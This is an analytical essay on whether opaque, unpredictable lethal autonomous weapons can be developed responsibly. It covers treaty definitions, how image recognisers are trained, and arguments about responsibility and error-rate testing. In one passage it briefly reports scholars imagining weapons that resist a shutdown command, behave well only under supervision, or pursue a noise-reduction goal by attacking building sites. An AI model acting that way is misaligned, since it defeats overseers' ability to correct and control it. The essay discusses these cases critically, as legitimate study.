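# Whether lethal autonomous weapons can be developed responsibly when they are opaque and unpredictable

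## Autonomous weapons, opacity and unpredictability

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets, including people, without further human action. Navies have used simple autonomous weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs rely on machine learning, in which developers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules. Such a program can find a tank in an image where no written rule would work, but its developers cannot fully explain how it reaches its answer or fully foresee what it will do in unfamiliar surroundings. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and governments disagree about whether anyone can develop such a weapon in a morally responsible way.

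### What makes a weapon autonomous

No treaty defines these weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries accepted a text worked out by a group of government experts, AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text, which is not law, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons joined to technological components, which together can identify, select and engage a target with force without the operator intervening. Mother Jones (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries pressed for binding rules at a conference in November 2026, that the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and that the meeting ended with two more years of talks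 because the convention works by consensus.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the doubt is reasonable. The experts spent two years on whether to add the word "identify" to "select" and "engage", according to *Target Selection by Machines*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. An earlier draft by the group's chair, included in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, used only "select" and "engage". Each added verb can narrow the definition, because a weapon must then do one more thing by itself to qualify. National positions differ even more. France has reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which excludes almost every weapon in service. The scholars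 Peter Asaro and Mark Gubrud would include any weapon that releases lethal force without a human supervisor's operation, decision or confirmation, and definitions that broad can include land mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the experts' draft wording "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

Aurel Sari (2026) compares rival definitions of autonomous weapons, including one from the US Defense Department and one from the experts' chair. Both require that the weapon select and engage a target without a human operator. Selection is the more important criterion. A remotely controlled aircraft may be thousands of kilometres from its pilot, but it is not autonomous in this sense because the pilot watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon. A guided missile may steer itself all the way to a tank, but it is not autonomous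 either if a soldier chose the tank and locked the missile onto it.

Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. The Israeli army's Lavender and The Gospel are examples. Journalists have described them as generating lists of people and objects to attack in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing them with weapons that carry out the attack themselves. With Lavender, a person still has to order the strike, even if they do so hastily.

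The hard cases are weapons that receive a description of a target instead of a particular target. Under the experts' earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* by the GGE on LAWS (2025), a weapon is still autonomous if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, the chair repeated that a weapon counts as autonomous if its users give it only a category of targets and the system itself determines which objects in that category to engage. The draft's definition also includes weapons that damage objects or merely injure people, so the word "lethal" excludes fewer weapons than it seems to.

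A weapon "selects" a target when its software, rather than a person, determines which object it attacks. The word is not meant to imply that the weapon has a mind. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that machines execute processes and do not decide or choose anything in the philosophical sense.

### Autonomy in present use

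The clearest examples are defensive. Close-in air-defence guns such as the American Phalanx date from the 1970s. They detect, track and fire on incoming missiles and aircraft using criteria that the crew sets beforehand. Israel's Trophy and Russia's Arena protect tanks in a similar way. Armies and navies accepted autonomy here early because a person could not react in the few seconds available. These weapons raise few of the worries about learned software because they work mainly on radar measurements such as speed and heading, guard a small space, and usually target missiles.

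In the war between Russia and Ukraine, AI is now used in attacks. Mother Jones reports that many drones there carry software that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach, where jamming or terrain can cut the pilot's radio link. A drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon if this software may switch to another vehicle when the first disappears, but not if it only guides the drone to the vehicle the pilot marked. The same airframe can operate either way, depending on its settings.

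There are reports of weapons attacking people without human control, but none has been firmly confirmed. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that a Turkish-made Kargu 2 drone had hunted down and attacked a human target there in 2020. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that ten drones with no human oversight had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers about two years earlier. Later in 2026 a Russian autonomous weapon was alleged to have killed three people in Ukraine. Press reports in May 2026, however, still described humans as in control of operations. Campaigners are more certain. Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn said in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that such weapons "are no longer a hypothetical future threat", based on the same growing body of reports.

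This uncertainty will be hard to remove. Autonomy is a property of software, so neither wreckage nor a video of the strike reliably shows whether a person approved the attack. Manufacturers benefit from overstating their products' autonomy, while a government accused of an unlawful killing benefits from understating it. Casualty figures help little. Drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones, but that count combines semi-autonomous drones with others and doesn't show what share of the casualties came from weapons that select their own targets.

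### An example: a munition that hunts armoured vehicles

Because the real cases are so unclear, a hypothetical weapon is more useful for argument. The example here is a small winged munition with a camera, a computer and a warhead. Its users draw a box on a map, say five kilometres by five, set a time limit of forty minutes, and launch it. The munition flies to the box and circles. Its computer passes each camera image to a recogniser, the software that classifies what the sensors detect as a target or not. When the recogniser classifies an object as an armoured vehicle with a high enough score over several images in a row, the munition dives on it and explodes. Nobody approves the attack, and nobody may be watching, since the weapon needs no radio link.

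The users have chosen the area, the time and the type of target, but not the specific vehicle, so the munition is autonomous under the experts' text. It may destroy the tank they hoped to find, or it may attack a bulldozer, a boxy ambulance or a vehicle from their own side. A wrong attack is any attack on a person or object that the users did not intend to attack or were not allowed to attack.

### How a recogniser learns

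To build the recogniser, developers first collect many thousands of images and label each one according to whether it shows an armoured vehicle. They then set up a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic. Its input is the brightness values of an image's pixels. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the output to the next layer. The final output is a score *s* between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the image shows an armoured vehicle. A working recogniser also locates the vehicle in the image, but the principle is the same.

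At the start the weights are random and so are the scores. Training changes the weights by means of a penalty. A common choice, for an image with the label "armoured vehicle", is

penalty = −log(*s*)

and for an image without one, −log(1 − *s*). A score of 0.9 for a real tank costs about 0.1; a score of 0.1 for the same tank costs about 2.3. The training program calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

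new weight = old weight − step size × (change in penalty per unit change in that weight)

It repeats this over the whole collection of images many times, until the scores match the labels well. The developers then usually freeze the weights, choose a threshold (0.9, for instance) above which the munition will treat an object as a target, and load the result onto the weapon's computer.

The developers choose the images, the labels, the shape of the network and the penalty, and training computes the weights from these, without anyone defining what a tank is. If most of the tanks in the collection stand on muddy tracks, a network that relies on mud to identify them will receive low penalties, and the training scores will not show that it does so.

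Even a recogniser small enough for a munition may have several million weights. A developer can print every one of them, but a single weight means nothing alone, because it modifies a number that depends on thousands of earlier weights and affects the score only together with thousands of later ones. A useful pattern, such as the outline of a turret, may be spread over many weights, and the same weights may contribute to quite different patterns in other images. Secrecy therefore explains little of the opacity, since a developer with complete access finds the weights about as hard to interpret as anyone else would.

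### Two kinds of opacity

Opacity is the degree to which developers or users cannot know how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. It depends on the person as well as the machine, a point Wood and Rebera take from the sociologist Jenna Burrell. They call a system opaque in practice when somebody could in theory understand it but the people concerned cannot. A soldier may lack the training, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy. An engineer with the training may lack the time to review the system, because it has too many weights and connections to go through or because developers retrain it every few weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version.

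A system is opaque in principle when no human, whether developer or user, can understand it. Wood and Rebera list several possible causes: nobody may yet know the mathematics that governs the system, nobody may be able to identify what its inner layers mean, or the system may rewrite its own program during operation, so that nobody can later be certain which code was running. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets have both kinds of opacity. Small learned models and programs made of written rules can avoid both.

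An army can reduce opacity in practice with money and patience, for example by training its operators better or slowing down the retraining. These measures do not reduce opacity in principle, so it matters whether that label is accurate. "In principle" is a strong phrase for a claim that is partly about present knowledge, as the word "yet" in the first of the causes shows. Researchers are working on methods for reading trained networks, and no theorem rules out their success. The distinction matters less for developers today, since neither kind of system comes with an explanation they can rely on.

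The harm an opaque recogniser can do depends on what it is attached to. In an example from Wood and Rebera, a security service uses one to flag possible threats, and it flags an unarmed man. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. In an autonomous weapon, the same error would lead to an attack, perhaps too far away for anyone to call it off. Users cannot simply avoid using the weapon where it tends to err, because they may not know which errors it tends to make.

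### Two kinds of unpredictability

Unpredictability is uncertainty about what a system will do, whereas opacity concerns how it works. Technical unpredictability comes from the system itself. With frozen weights, the munition's recogniser will normally give the same score to the same image every time. But no two images from a battlefield are the same, and the only sure way to learn the score for a new image is to run the recogniser on it. Even small differences between images can change the score a lot. Researchers have shown that changes to pixels too slight for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an object with high confidence. Cruder changes can also cause errors. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an image recogniser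 classified the apple as an iPod.

Operational unpredictability comes from the environment a system operates in, and it remains when the system works exactly as designed. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) imagined a fully autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone could be technically predictable and exceptionally reliable, but its users still could not say where it would turn, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Likewise, even if the circling munition's recogniser never errs, its users do not know which armoured vehicle it will find first, when it will find it, or whether a family will be walking past. The enemy also has every reason to put out decoys and hide tanks under nets.

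The two kinds occur together when a system encounters a rare combination of conditions that nobody thought to test, such as low sun, a wet road and a tractor with a pipe across its roof. In a later UNIDIR report, Holland Michel said that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". He calls them "known unknowns" because developers can be sure that some failures will occur but cannot say which. Testing can partly establish how often they occur.

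Opacity and unpredictability can each occur without the other. A land mine is transparent, since anyone can take it apart and see how pressure on the plate sets off the fuse, but the soldier who buries it cannot predict who will step on it or when. A learned recogniser that separates two kinds of bolt in a factory is opaque, since nobody can read its weights. Yet if the lamp, camera and belt speed stay the same, then after a million bolts the manager can predict very well what it will do with the next one. That prediction is based only on the recogniser's record, so it is no longer justified once someone replaces the lamp. If the machine were transparent, an engineer could work out from its mechanism whether the new lamp matters, but because it is opaque, the manager has to test it on another batch of bolts.

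### Developing, deploying and using

Discussions of responsibility often fail to distinguish between developing, deploying and using a weapon. Developing a weapon means designing, training and testing it, which includes choosing the images and labels, setting the threshold, and stating the conditions for which the weapon is fit. Deploying it means bringing it into service by buying it, issuing it to units, training their members and writing the rules for when they may launch it. Using it means activating it on a given day over a given area. For the munition, these tasks might fall respectively to a company's engineers, a defence ministry with its military staff, and a commander in the field.

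The engineers know what was in the training images but not where the munition will fly, while the commander knows the ground and the weather but may know nothing about the images. A commander may recklessly launch a carefully developed weapon over a town, and even a careful commander cannot fix a recogniser that responds to mud. Development can also continue after a weapon has been used, as when engineers retrain the recogniser on images from recent attacks and send out the new weights during a war.

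The states' text of September 2026 says little about the design and development of autonomous weapons. Its final version affirms the need for human control and judgment, but some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text lost its references to design and development, as well as those to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

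## The argument that such weapons cannot be developed responsibly

Critics say opaque weapons lack predictability and explainability, both of which governments dropped from their text in September 2026. Liz O'Sullivan worked for Clarifai, an American AI company, and asked its chief executive to sign a pledge never to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. She resigned after he told a company meeting that he was willing to sell the technology to the government. Her 2019 essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work*, gives six objections to such weapons, including their opacity. If an opaque weapon kills someone and people ask "Why did you kill that person", she wrote, "the complete lack of an answer simply will not do".

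The other complaint is about foresight, and the two together make an argument:

1. Responsible developers must be able to foresee when their weapon will attack wrongly, well enough to prevent such attacks or to warn users where not to launch it.
2. They must also be able to explain a wrong attack afterwards, well enough to correct the fault and answer for the harm.
3. If the weapon is opaque and its surroundings are open, so that people and things nobody expected can enter them, developers can do neither.
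4. Nobody may impose a risk of death on others without being able to do both.

The conclusion is that nobody can responsibly develop an opaque autonomous weapon for open surroundings.

If the recogniser in the munition that hunts armoured vehicles relied on mud to identify tanks, engineers who knew this could add images of tanks on asphalt to the training collection, or warn commanders not to launch over farm tracks. They could do neither if they knew only that the recogniser makes mistakes of some kind. How much foresight the argument requires depends on what "when" means. An engineer may be able to predict the rate of errors, such as about one wrong attack in 200, or the conditions in which they cluster, such as wet roads at dusk, but nobody can predict which launch will end in a wrong attack. It is reasonable to require engineers to foresee rates and conditions, but requiring them to foresee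 each error would rule out every weapon ever made.

Developers' knowledge of rates and conditions also goes out of date. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists drift, a loss of performance after deployment, among the problems that rules for older autonomous weapons do not address. Drift can affect a recogniser even if its weights never change. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, mention changes in military uniforms, which can make a system worse at classifying combatants as a war goes on.

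The duty to explain is more controversial. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers mainly need predictability. If they know when a weapon will and will not work correctly, they can use it ethically and lawfully without knowing why it behaves as it does. But Wood also thinks explanations are valuable to the engineers who design a system or investigate new and unwanted behaviour in it, so his argument relieves commanders, but not developers, of the duty to explain.

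O'Sullivan's objection about opacity does not apply to her own example of a fully autonomous weapon in service, the Israeli Harpy 2 drone, though her other objections may. As she describes it, the drone searches for enemy radar signals and dives on the source. If it hit a civilian radar station, its engineers could probably explain why.

Explanation is still needed when a system tests well. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether it is enough that a system gave acceptable answers in tests. The system may have reached those answers for the wrong reasons, as a recogniser that relies on mud would, and the same logic may later produce disastrous ones.

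The premise about lethal risk needs some defence, because people routinely impose small risks of death on one another by driving or selling medicines. Usually those at risk also benefit, have agreed, or can at least find out how large the risk is. None of this is true of a family walking past the munition's target. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has a related rule forbidding attacks with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* questions whether a weapon with significant unreliability or unpredictability can meet this requirement. The word "significant" makes this a question of how much unreliability is too much, rather than an absolute ban.

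Objections from human dignity do not depend on opacity. Heyns (2017), for example, would forbid full autonomy even if machines clearly surpassed people at targeting, and so would forbid a perfectly transparent weapon too. John Forge's objection in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021) is broader and does not depend on opacity either. He holds that a moral person does no weapons research of any kind, while Jai Galliott argues that a blanket prohibition on AI in weapons would have unintended consequences.

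### Impossible in principle, for now, or for some uses

Critics often fail to distinguish three conclusions. The strongest is that responsible development is impossible in principle, so no future discovery would help. A weaker one is that it is impossible with present methods. The weakest is that it is impossible for some uses, such as hunting vehicles in a town, but possible for others, such as shooting down missiles over open sea. A government that accepts the strongest conclusion has reason to ban development permanently, whereas one that accepts only the second might fund research but not deploy the results.

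Colijn and Podar come close to the strongest conclusion, arguing that even rigorous testing cannot make these weapons predictable because "it is impossible to control or measure what we do not understand". This is false as a general claim, since the factory manager could measure the bolt recogniser's errors without understanding it. Several of the dangers they list also require a system that pursues a goal and adapts its behaviour, whereas the munition's frozen recogniser only classifies images. They imagine weapons that resist a shutdown command or behave well only under supervision, and one that attacks building sites and fireworks because its task is to reduce the sound of gunfire. Colijn and Podar are right that testers cannot measure what nobody has thought of measuring, but more varied trials can reduce this limitation.

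Arithmetic gives a better reason for pessimism. The ethicists Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argued in 2022 that predicting everything a system might do in its surroundings is not logically impossible but is unfeasible, because there are too many variables. Consider an image of only 100 by 100 pixels, and let each pixel become one shade lighter, become one shade darker or stay the same. The number of possible results is

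3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁷¹

No computer will ever run a recogniser on every possible input, so responsible development would be impossible if it required exhaustive testing. Other fields do not require it. Aircraft engineers do not test a wing in every possible gust, but they have a theory of how wings respond to gusts between the ones they tested. The developers of an opaque recogniser have no comparable theory.

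Boothby expects explainability to improve. He also expects governments to treat trust in a system as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on the system's purpose and the damage an error would do. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, likewise accepts that the technology may improve but puts the burden of proof on the engineers. In the meantime, he considers it reckless to deploy an inherently unpredictable weapon in most of the places where states have fought over the past 25 years, though he makes an exception for extremely remote environments. Developers should still be careful about what they call remote. In one of his own examples, an autonomous submarine on the high seas might mistake a boat carrying refugees for an enemy vessel.

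Wood and Rebera take a similar position on use. They think a commander should not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. In one of their examples, a commander faces so many threats at once that her own judgment is about to fail. She might then hand the whole targeting process to an opaque system, but only against a limited set of targets, such as incoming missiles and drones.

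The evidence so far supports the two weaker conclusions but not the strongest one. If a weapon is acceptable only within limits, however, its developers have to consider whether those limits will hold. A company that designs the munition for empty desert does not control where buyers launch it. Its engineers can make the software ignore targets outside fixed coordinates. This helps, but a buyer at war may demand new coordinates.

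### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard's main argument is about who can be blamed for the damage these weapons do. Machines cannot be responsible for it, so people must be, and their responsibility has to be what Taddeo and Blanchard call meaningful. It is justified only if the person intended the effect and brought it about, and it is fair only if the person had enough information to consider the alternatives. The person must also accept the blame or praise as a judgment on his or her own character. A general who answers for every weapon merely because of his rank is therefore not meaningfully responsible. Like Robert Sparrow in 2007, they hold that an army owes its enemies, at a minimum, that someone accept responsibility for their deaths.

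On the traditional view, which they adopt, someone is fairly responsible for an effect only under four conditions:

- **Intention:** the person meant to bring about the effect.
- **Causation:** the person's decision or action caused it.
- **Consequence:** the person understood the effects, their moral value and the blame or praise that would follow.
- **Choice:** the person was free to act differently.

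Taddeo and Blanchard set choice aside, because whether people have free will has nothing to do with AI. They argue that unpredictability undermines the other three. Suppose the munition attacks an ambulance. One engineer labelled images, another set the threshold, a ministry bought the weapon and an officer drew a box on a map. Each did something harmless by itself, and none of them intended the attack. Someone who means to cause one thing does not necessarily mean to cause its effects. And since nobody could foresee the attack, nobody could weigh it beforehand.

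Taddeo and Blanchard consider cases in which a weapon's behaviour follows correctly from its design and surroundings but nobody could have anticipated it. They think negligence does not cover such cases, because negligence concerns faults that people could and should have considered and prevented.

The point about causation is weaker than the rest. Alice did cause the second thing, whether or not she meant to, and the engineers did help cause the destruction of the ambulance. They lacked intention and foresight. The conditions may also be too strict. People blame a drunk driver who kills someone, even if he intended nobody's death and could not have said whom he would hit, because he knew he was endangering somebody. Leveringhaus similarly argues that those who deploy an autonomous weapon know it is likely to behave in unforeseen ways and choose to impose that risk.

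Taddeo and Blanchard's solution also starts from the knowledge that an autonomous weapon may do something that the people who design, develop or use it did not predict. If they go ahead anyway, they can take a "moral gambit" by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever happens, hoping that nothing unwanted does. The gambit must be voluntary, so nobody can be ordered to take it or have to take it as part of a job or rank. Those who take it must know the risks and do their best to limit the harm. The philosopher Chomanski doubts that armies would ever hold anyone to such a promise.

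They allow the gambit for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones. They define a lethal weapon as one whose users aim to kill or permanently injure people. A weapon whose users aim to incapacitate people or destroy equipment can count as non-lethal, even if it sometimes kills. Taking the gambit with a lethal weapon means betting with other people's lives, and being willing to take the blame does not entitle anyone to do that.

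Taddeo and Blanchard consider the case of civilians simple. The principle of distinction, the duty to attack only military targets, makes civilians immune from attack at all times, and a weapon that selects human targets unpredictably does not respect that immunity.

The argument is harder to make for soldiers, because many philosophers think that soldiers give up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard grant this for the sake of argument, but reply that soldiers give up the right only on certain terms. One is that the enemy kills only out of military necessity. An autonomous weapon might meet this condition in a supreme emergency, when a nation's survival is at stake, but such emergencies are rare, and the speed of these weapons would tempt armies to call them necessary too easily. Another term comes from the moral equality of combatants, the principle that soldiers on both sides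 have the same rights and duties in battle. It entitles soldiers to expect that the enemy will not kill them in a wanton or cavalier way. Killing a soldier through behaviour nobody intended, or because an officer lost a bet, violates these terms.

The refusal is more convincing for civilians than for soldiers. Leveringhaus compares software selecting one soldier from several to a mortar shell fired towards enemy positions, which may kill any or none of the soldiers nearby. In both cases a person has decided to attack enemy combatants, and chance or circumstance determines which of them dies. He uses the comparison against claims about dignity, but it applies here too. If a mortar crew does not treat its victims cavalierly, it is unclear why the users of the autonomous munition would, as long as it kills the kind of soldier they meant to attack.

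Even the case for civilians is not as simple as Taddeo and Blanchard suggest. On the traditional account, which Leveringhaus takes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, civilians are immune from intentional attack but not from all harm. An army may cause civilian deaths that it foresees but does not intend, provided that it does not use the deaths as a means to its ends, they are not excessive for the good achieved, and it has taken due care. The munition's users do not intend to hit an ambulance. Whether they and the developers took due care depends on how likely a hit was and on what they did to find out that likelihood.

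The same question about likelihood arises for non-lethal weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard concede that these weapons can kill. They require assurance that the risk is as low as possible, but leave it to further work to determine what level is acceptable. If a small risk of killing is acceptable in a weapon meant only to disable, they need a further reason why an equal risk of killing the wrong person is unacceptable in a weapon meant to kill.

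Their definition also leaves the munition's status unclear. Its users aim to destroy a vehicle, which is equipment, but they normally expect to kill the crew as well. A manufacturer could call it a weapon against equipment and claim that the milder rule applies. Leveringhaus thinks that armed forces will mostly want autonomous weapons for targets that machines can identify easily, such as tanks, submarines and radar stations, so such unclear cases may be the most common.

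For non-lethal weapons Taddeo and Blanchard add eight recommendations, which they address to armed forces but which also bear on manufacturers:

1. Buy systems that use interpretable models, which are simple enough in form for people to follow their reasoning directly, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards.
2. Find out which features make the weapon's selection of targets unpredictable, and improve them.
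3. Give the people who decide on its use a thorough understanding of the technology and of the area of operations.
4. Keep information about the weapon's specifications, development and purchase open to them.
5. Justify every use by its necessity and by an analysis of risks and benefits.
6. Take measures to prevent deaths, such as a remote switch.
7. Set up a procedure for identifying mistakes and making amends.
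8. Have auditors examine the ethics of the weapon and of the way the forces acquire and deploy it.

A developer of lethal weapons could follow nearly all of this list, but Taddeo and Blanchard would still object, because the remaining unpredictability would make the weapon a gambit with other people's lives. Strictly speaking, they conclude only that deployment is unacceptable, and an engineer who tests a prototype on an empty range risks nobody's life. Their conclusion extends to development because they count designers and developers among those who take the gambit, and because companies rarely build weapons they expect nobody to use.

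### Whether the argument proves too much

Artillery and soldiers also kill people by mistake, and nobody can foresee most of these mistakes individually. If such mistakes were enough to make a weapon impermissible, armies could use almost no weapons. The argument would then rule out too much, unless its supporters are pacifists or can point to a relevant difference.

*I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019), a reply to O'Sullivan, describes two mistakes by American forces in Afghanistan. In 2011 soldiers saw what they took to be men digging and moving rocks to build a fighting position, at least one of them with a weapon across his back. Their commander authorised an air attack. The group were in fact girls cutting grass with sickles. In 2015 a gunship sent to strike a building occupied by Taliban fighters in Kunduz instead struck a nearby hospital of similar shape, killing about 40 civilians. One of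 the crew had asked beforehand whether the people outside might be civilians. Kovite believes that well-designed software would be less prone to the reasoning errors behind these attacks, but she reports no test of such software.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues more generally that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, feels no fear or anger and always does what he intends, and that psychological research shows no such soldier exists. He predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with humanitarian law better than people ever have. Critics reply that they never assumed soldiers to be good. The argument here does not assume this either, since none of its premises mentions soldiers. But the premises set a standard for imposing lethal risk, and anyone who accepts that standard must also apply it to soldiers and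 guns.

Against the comparison with artillery there is a good answer. A shell scatters around a target that someone has chosen, whereas a recogniser's error chooses another target. If a gun's shells spread equally in all directions around the aim point, following the usual bell curve, the chance that one lands more than *r* metres away is

exp(−*r*² / 2σ²)

where σ, in metres, measures the spread. With σ at 100 metres, about one shell in 90 lands more than 300 metres from the aim point, and about one in 3,000 lands more than 400 metres from it. Gunners who know of a school 400 metres from the target can judge the danger before they fire, and can decide not to.

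The munition's target has no such circle around it. A tractor four kilometres from the nearest tank may be in more danger than a lorry a few hundred metres from one, because the risk depends on how much each vehicle resembles a tank to the recogniser. Gunners can measure distance on a map, but nobody has an equivalent way to measure resemblance when the recogniser is opaque.

This answer works only for a gun that fires at the right coordinates. At Kunduz, people mistook one building for another, which changed the target just as a recogniser's error does. The distinction therefore separates the munition from the shell, but not from the soldiers who decide where to aim.

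Critics need other differences to distinguish the munition from soldiers. Boothby suggests that investigators can understand human errors and learn from them, though Kovite denies that people know their own reasons so well. Leveringhaus also replies that autonomous weapons will not replace soldiers like for like, so human error will continue alongside machine error, that the weapons are unlikely at present to perform better than people, and that a fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than a single soldier.

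The reply about human error is incomplete, because if the munition replaced an artillery barrage on a town, wrongful deaths might fall even though soldiers elsewhere kept making mistakes. The reply about performance dates from 2022, and only measured error rates could settle it. The reply about damage is harder to dismiss, and becomes stronger when an army uses many copies of the same weapon. Suppose an army launches 500 munitions in an offensive, and each has a 1 percent chance of making a wrong attack. If the errors are independent, the army should expect about 5 wrong attacks, and more than 15 would be very rare. But all 500 recognisers have the same weights. In the extreme case, every error comes from one flaw, such as a reaction to wet roads, that appears in one offensive out of a hundred and affects every munition. The average is still 5 wrong attacks per offensive, but 99 offensives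 have none and the other has 500. Soldiers can also share an error, for instance when they all rely on the same false report, but their brains are not identical.

It is also not absurd to conclude that an existing weapon is too unpredictable to use. Most countries have joined a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which explode whether a soldier or a child steps on them. People understand how mines work, so opacity was not the problem. O'Sullivan does not count mines as autonomous weapons, but the ban shows that governments sometimes reject a weapon because its users cannot know whom it will kill.

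The objection therefore defeats any version of the argument in which one unforeseeable death is enough to condemn a weapon, but not a version that requires developers to know how often, and under what conditions, their weapon attacks the wrong target. Gunners know this about the scatter of their shells, and the developers of an opaque target-recognition system would have to learn it by testing.

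## Testing how often the weapon attacks the wrong target

Engineers who cannot interpret a target recogniser's weights can still show it images and count its mistakes. The resulting error rate, such as one wrong attack in 1,000, applies only to conditions like those of the test, so developers have to state the intended conditions of use first. They then collect images that match those conditions, run trials in simulation and in the field, compare the error rate with a limit they set beforehand, and repeat the trials after every change to the software. States have legal duties to test new weapons, but a responsible developer would need the error rate even without those duties.

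### Setting up the test

Engineers call the intended conditions of use the operational design domain. For the munition that hunts armoured vehicles, it might be temperate farmland in daylight, with no snow, no town inside the search box, and visibility of at least three kilometres. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing such a domain with probabilities. How often each condition occurs matters because if only one test image in a hundred shows rain, the overall error rate in testing is a poor estimate of the error rate in a province where it rains every third day.

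Suitable images are scarce. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, armed forces may have plenty of satellite or drone imagery but very little of anything else, and Russian missiles are harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians. Researchers partly fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones. The war in Ukraine has produced a much larger supply. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of video, all of it from that one war.

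Colijn and Podar describe the usual test of a learned program, in which data scientists randomly split one collection of images into two parts, train the program on the first and test it on the second. This shows whether the program has merely memorised its training images, but it would not show that a recogniser relies on mud, because the tanks in both parts stand on the same muddy tracks. A better test uses images from other places, months and cameras, and the engineers never train the program on those images.

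Testers also have to decide what counts as a wrong attack. A recogniser can correctly identify a tank, but attacking it would still be wrong if it belonged to the weapon's own side or its crew were surrendering. Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) is about recognising surrender, which a test collection of tanks and tractors would not measure.

Testing the recogniser alone is also not enough. In July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, drawing on New York Times reporting, gives the account of Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage. They believe that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, that it selected its own target on the final stretch, and that its makers had trained it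 to recognise propane tanks. It failed to steer round a building and never reached its target. If this is right, the recogniser might still have passed a test with images of propane tanks.

Engineers can simulate a scene, such as a tractor with a pipe across its roof on a wet road, thousands of times with small changes. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include, and a recogniser may respond differently to computer-generated images than to photographs. Engineers can check for these problems in field trials by flying the munition without a warhead over real vehicles, recreating the same scenes in the simulator and comparing the two error rates. If the rates differ widely, the simulated results deserve little weight, however many there are.

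The acceptable rate of attacks on the wrong target should be set before the trials begin, because a developer who has spent years on a weapon will find reasons to accept whatever rate the trials produce.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose that each trial ends in a wrong attack with the same probability *p*, and that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* trials without a wrong attack is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would give such a faultless run a chance of less than 5 percent. The largest value they cannot reject is the 95 percent upper bound:

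upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for medical studies in which no patient suffers the side effect being studied. Drug-safety specialists call the approximation the rule of three, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

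To show that the munition makes fewer than 1 wrong attack in 1,000, its developers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a single one. Even then the weapon may not be safe enough. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the army makes 500 attacks with it, the chance of at least one wrong attack is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent. The 95 percent also leaves room for luck. A weapon with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 will get through 3,000 trials without a wrong attack about one time in 20. If a manufacturer submits 20 different versions, all exactly that bad, and each gets a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

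A weapon that meets the limit can still fail the test. A munition that makes one wrong attack in 2,000 has half the error rate the limit allows, but only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a wrong attack. To pass reliably, it would have to be much safer than the limit requires. At one wrong attack in 20,000, it would pass about 86 percent of the time.

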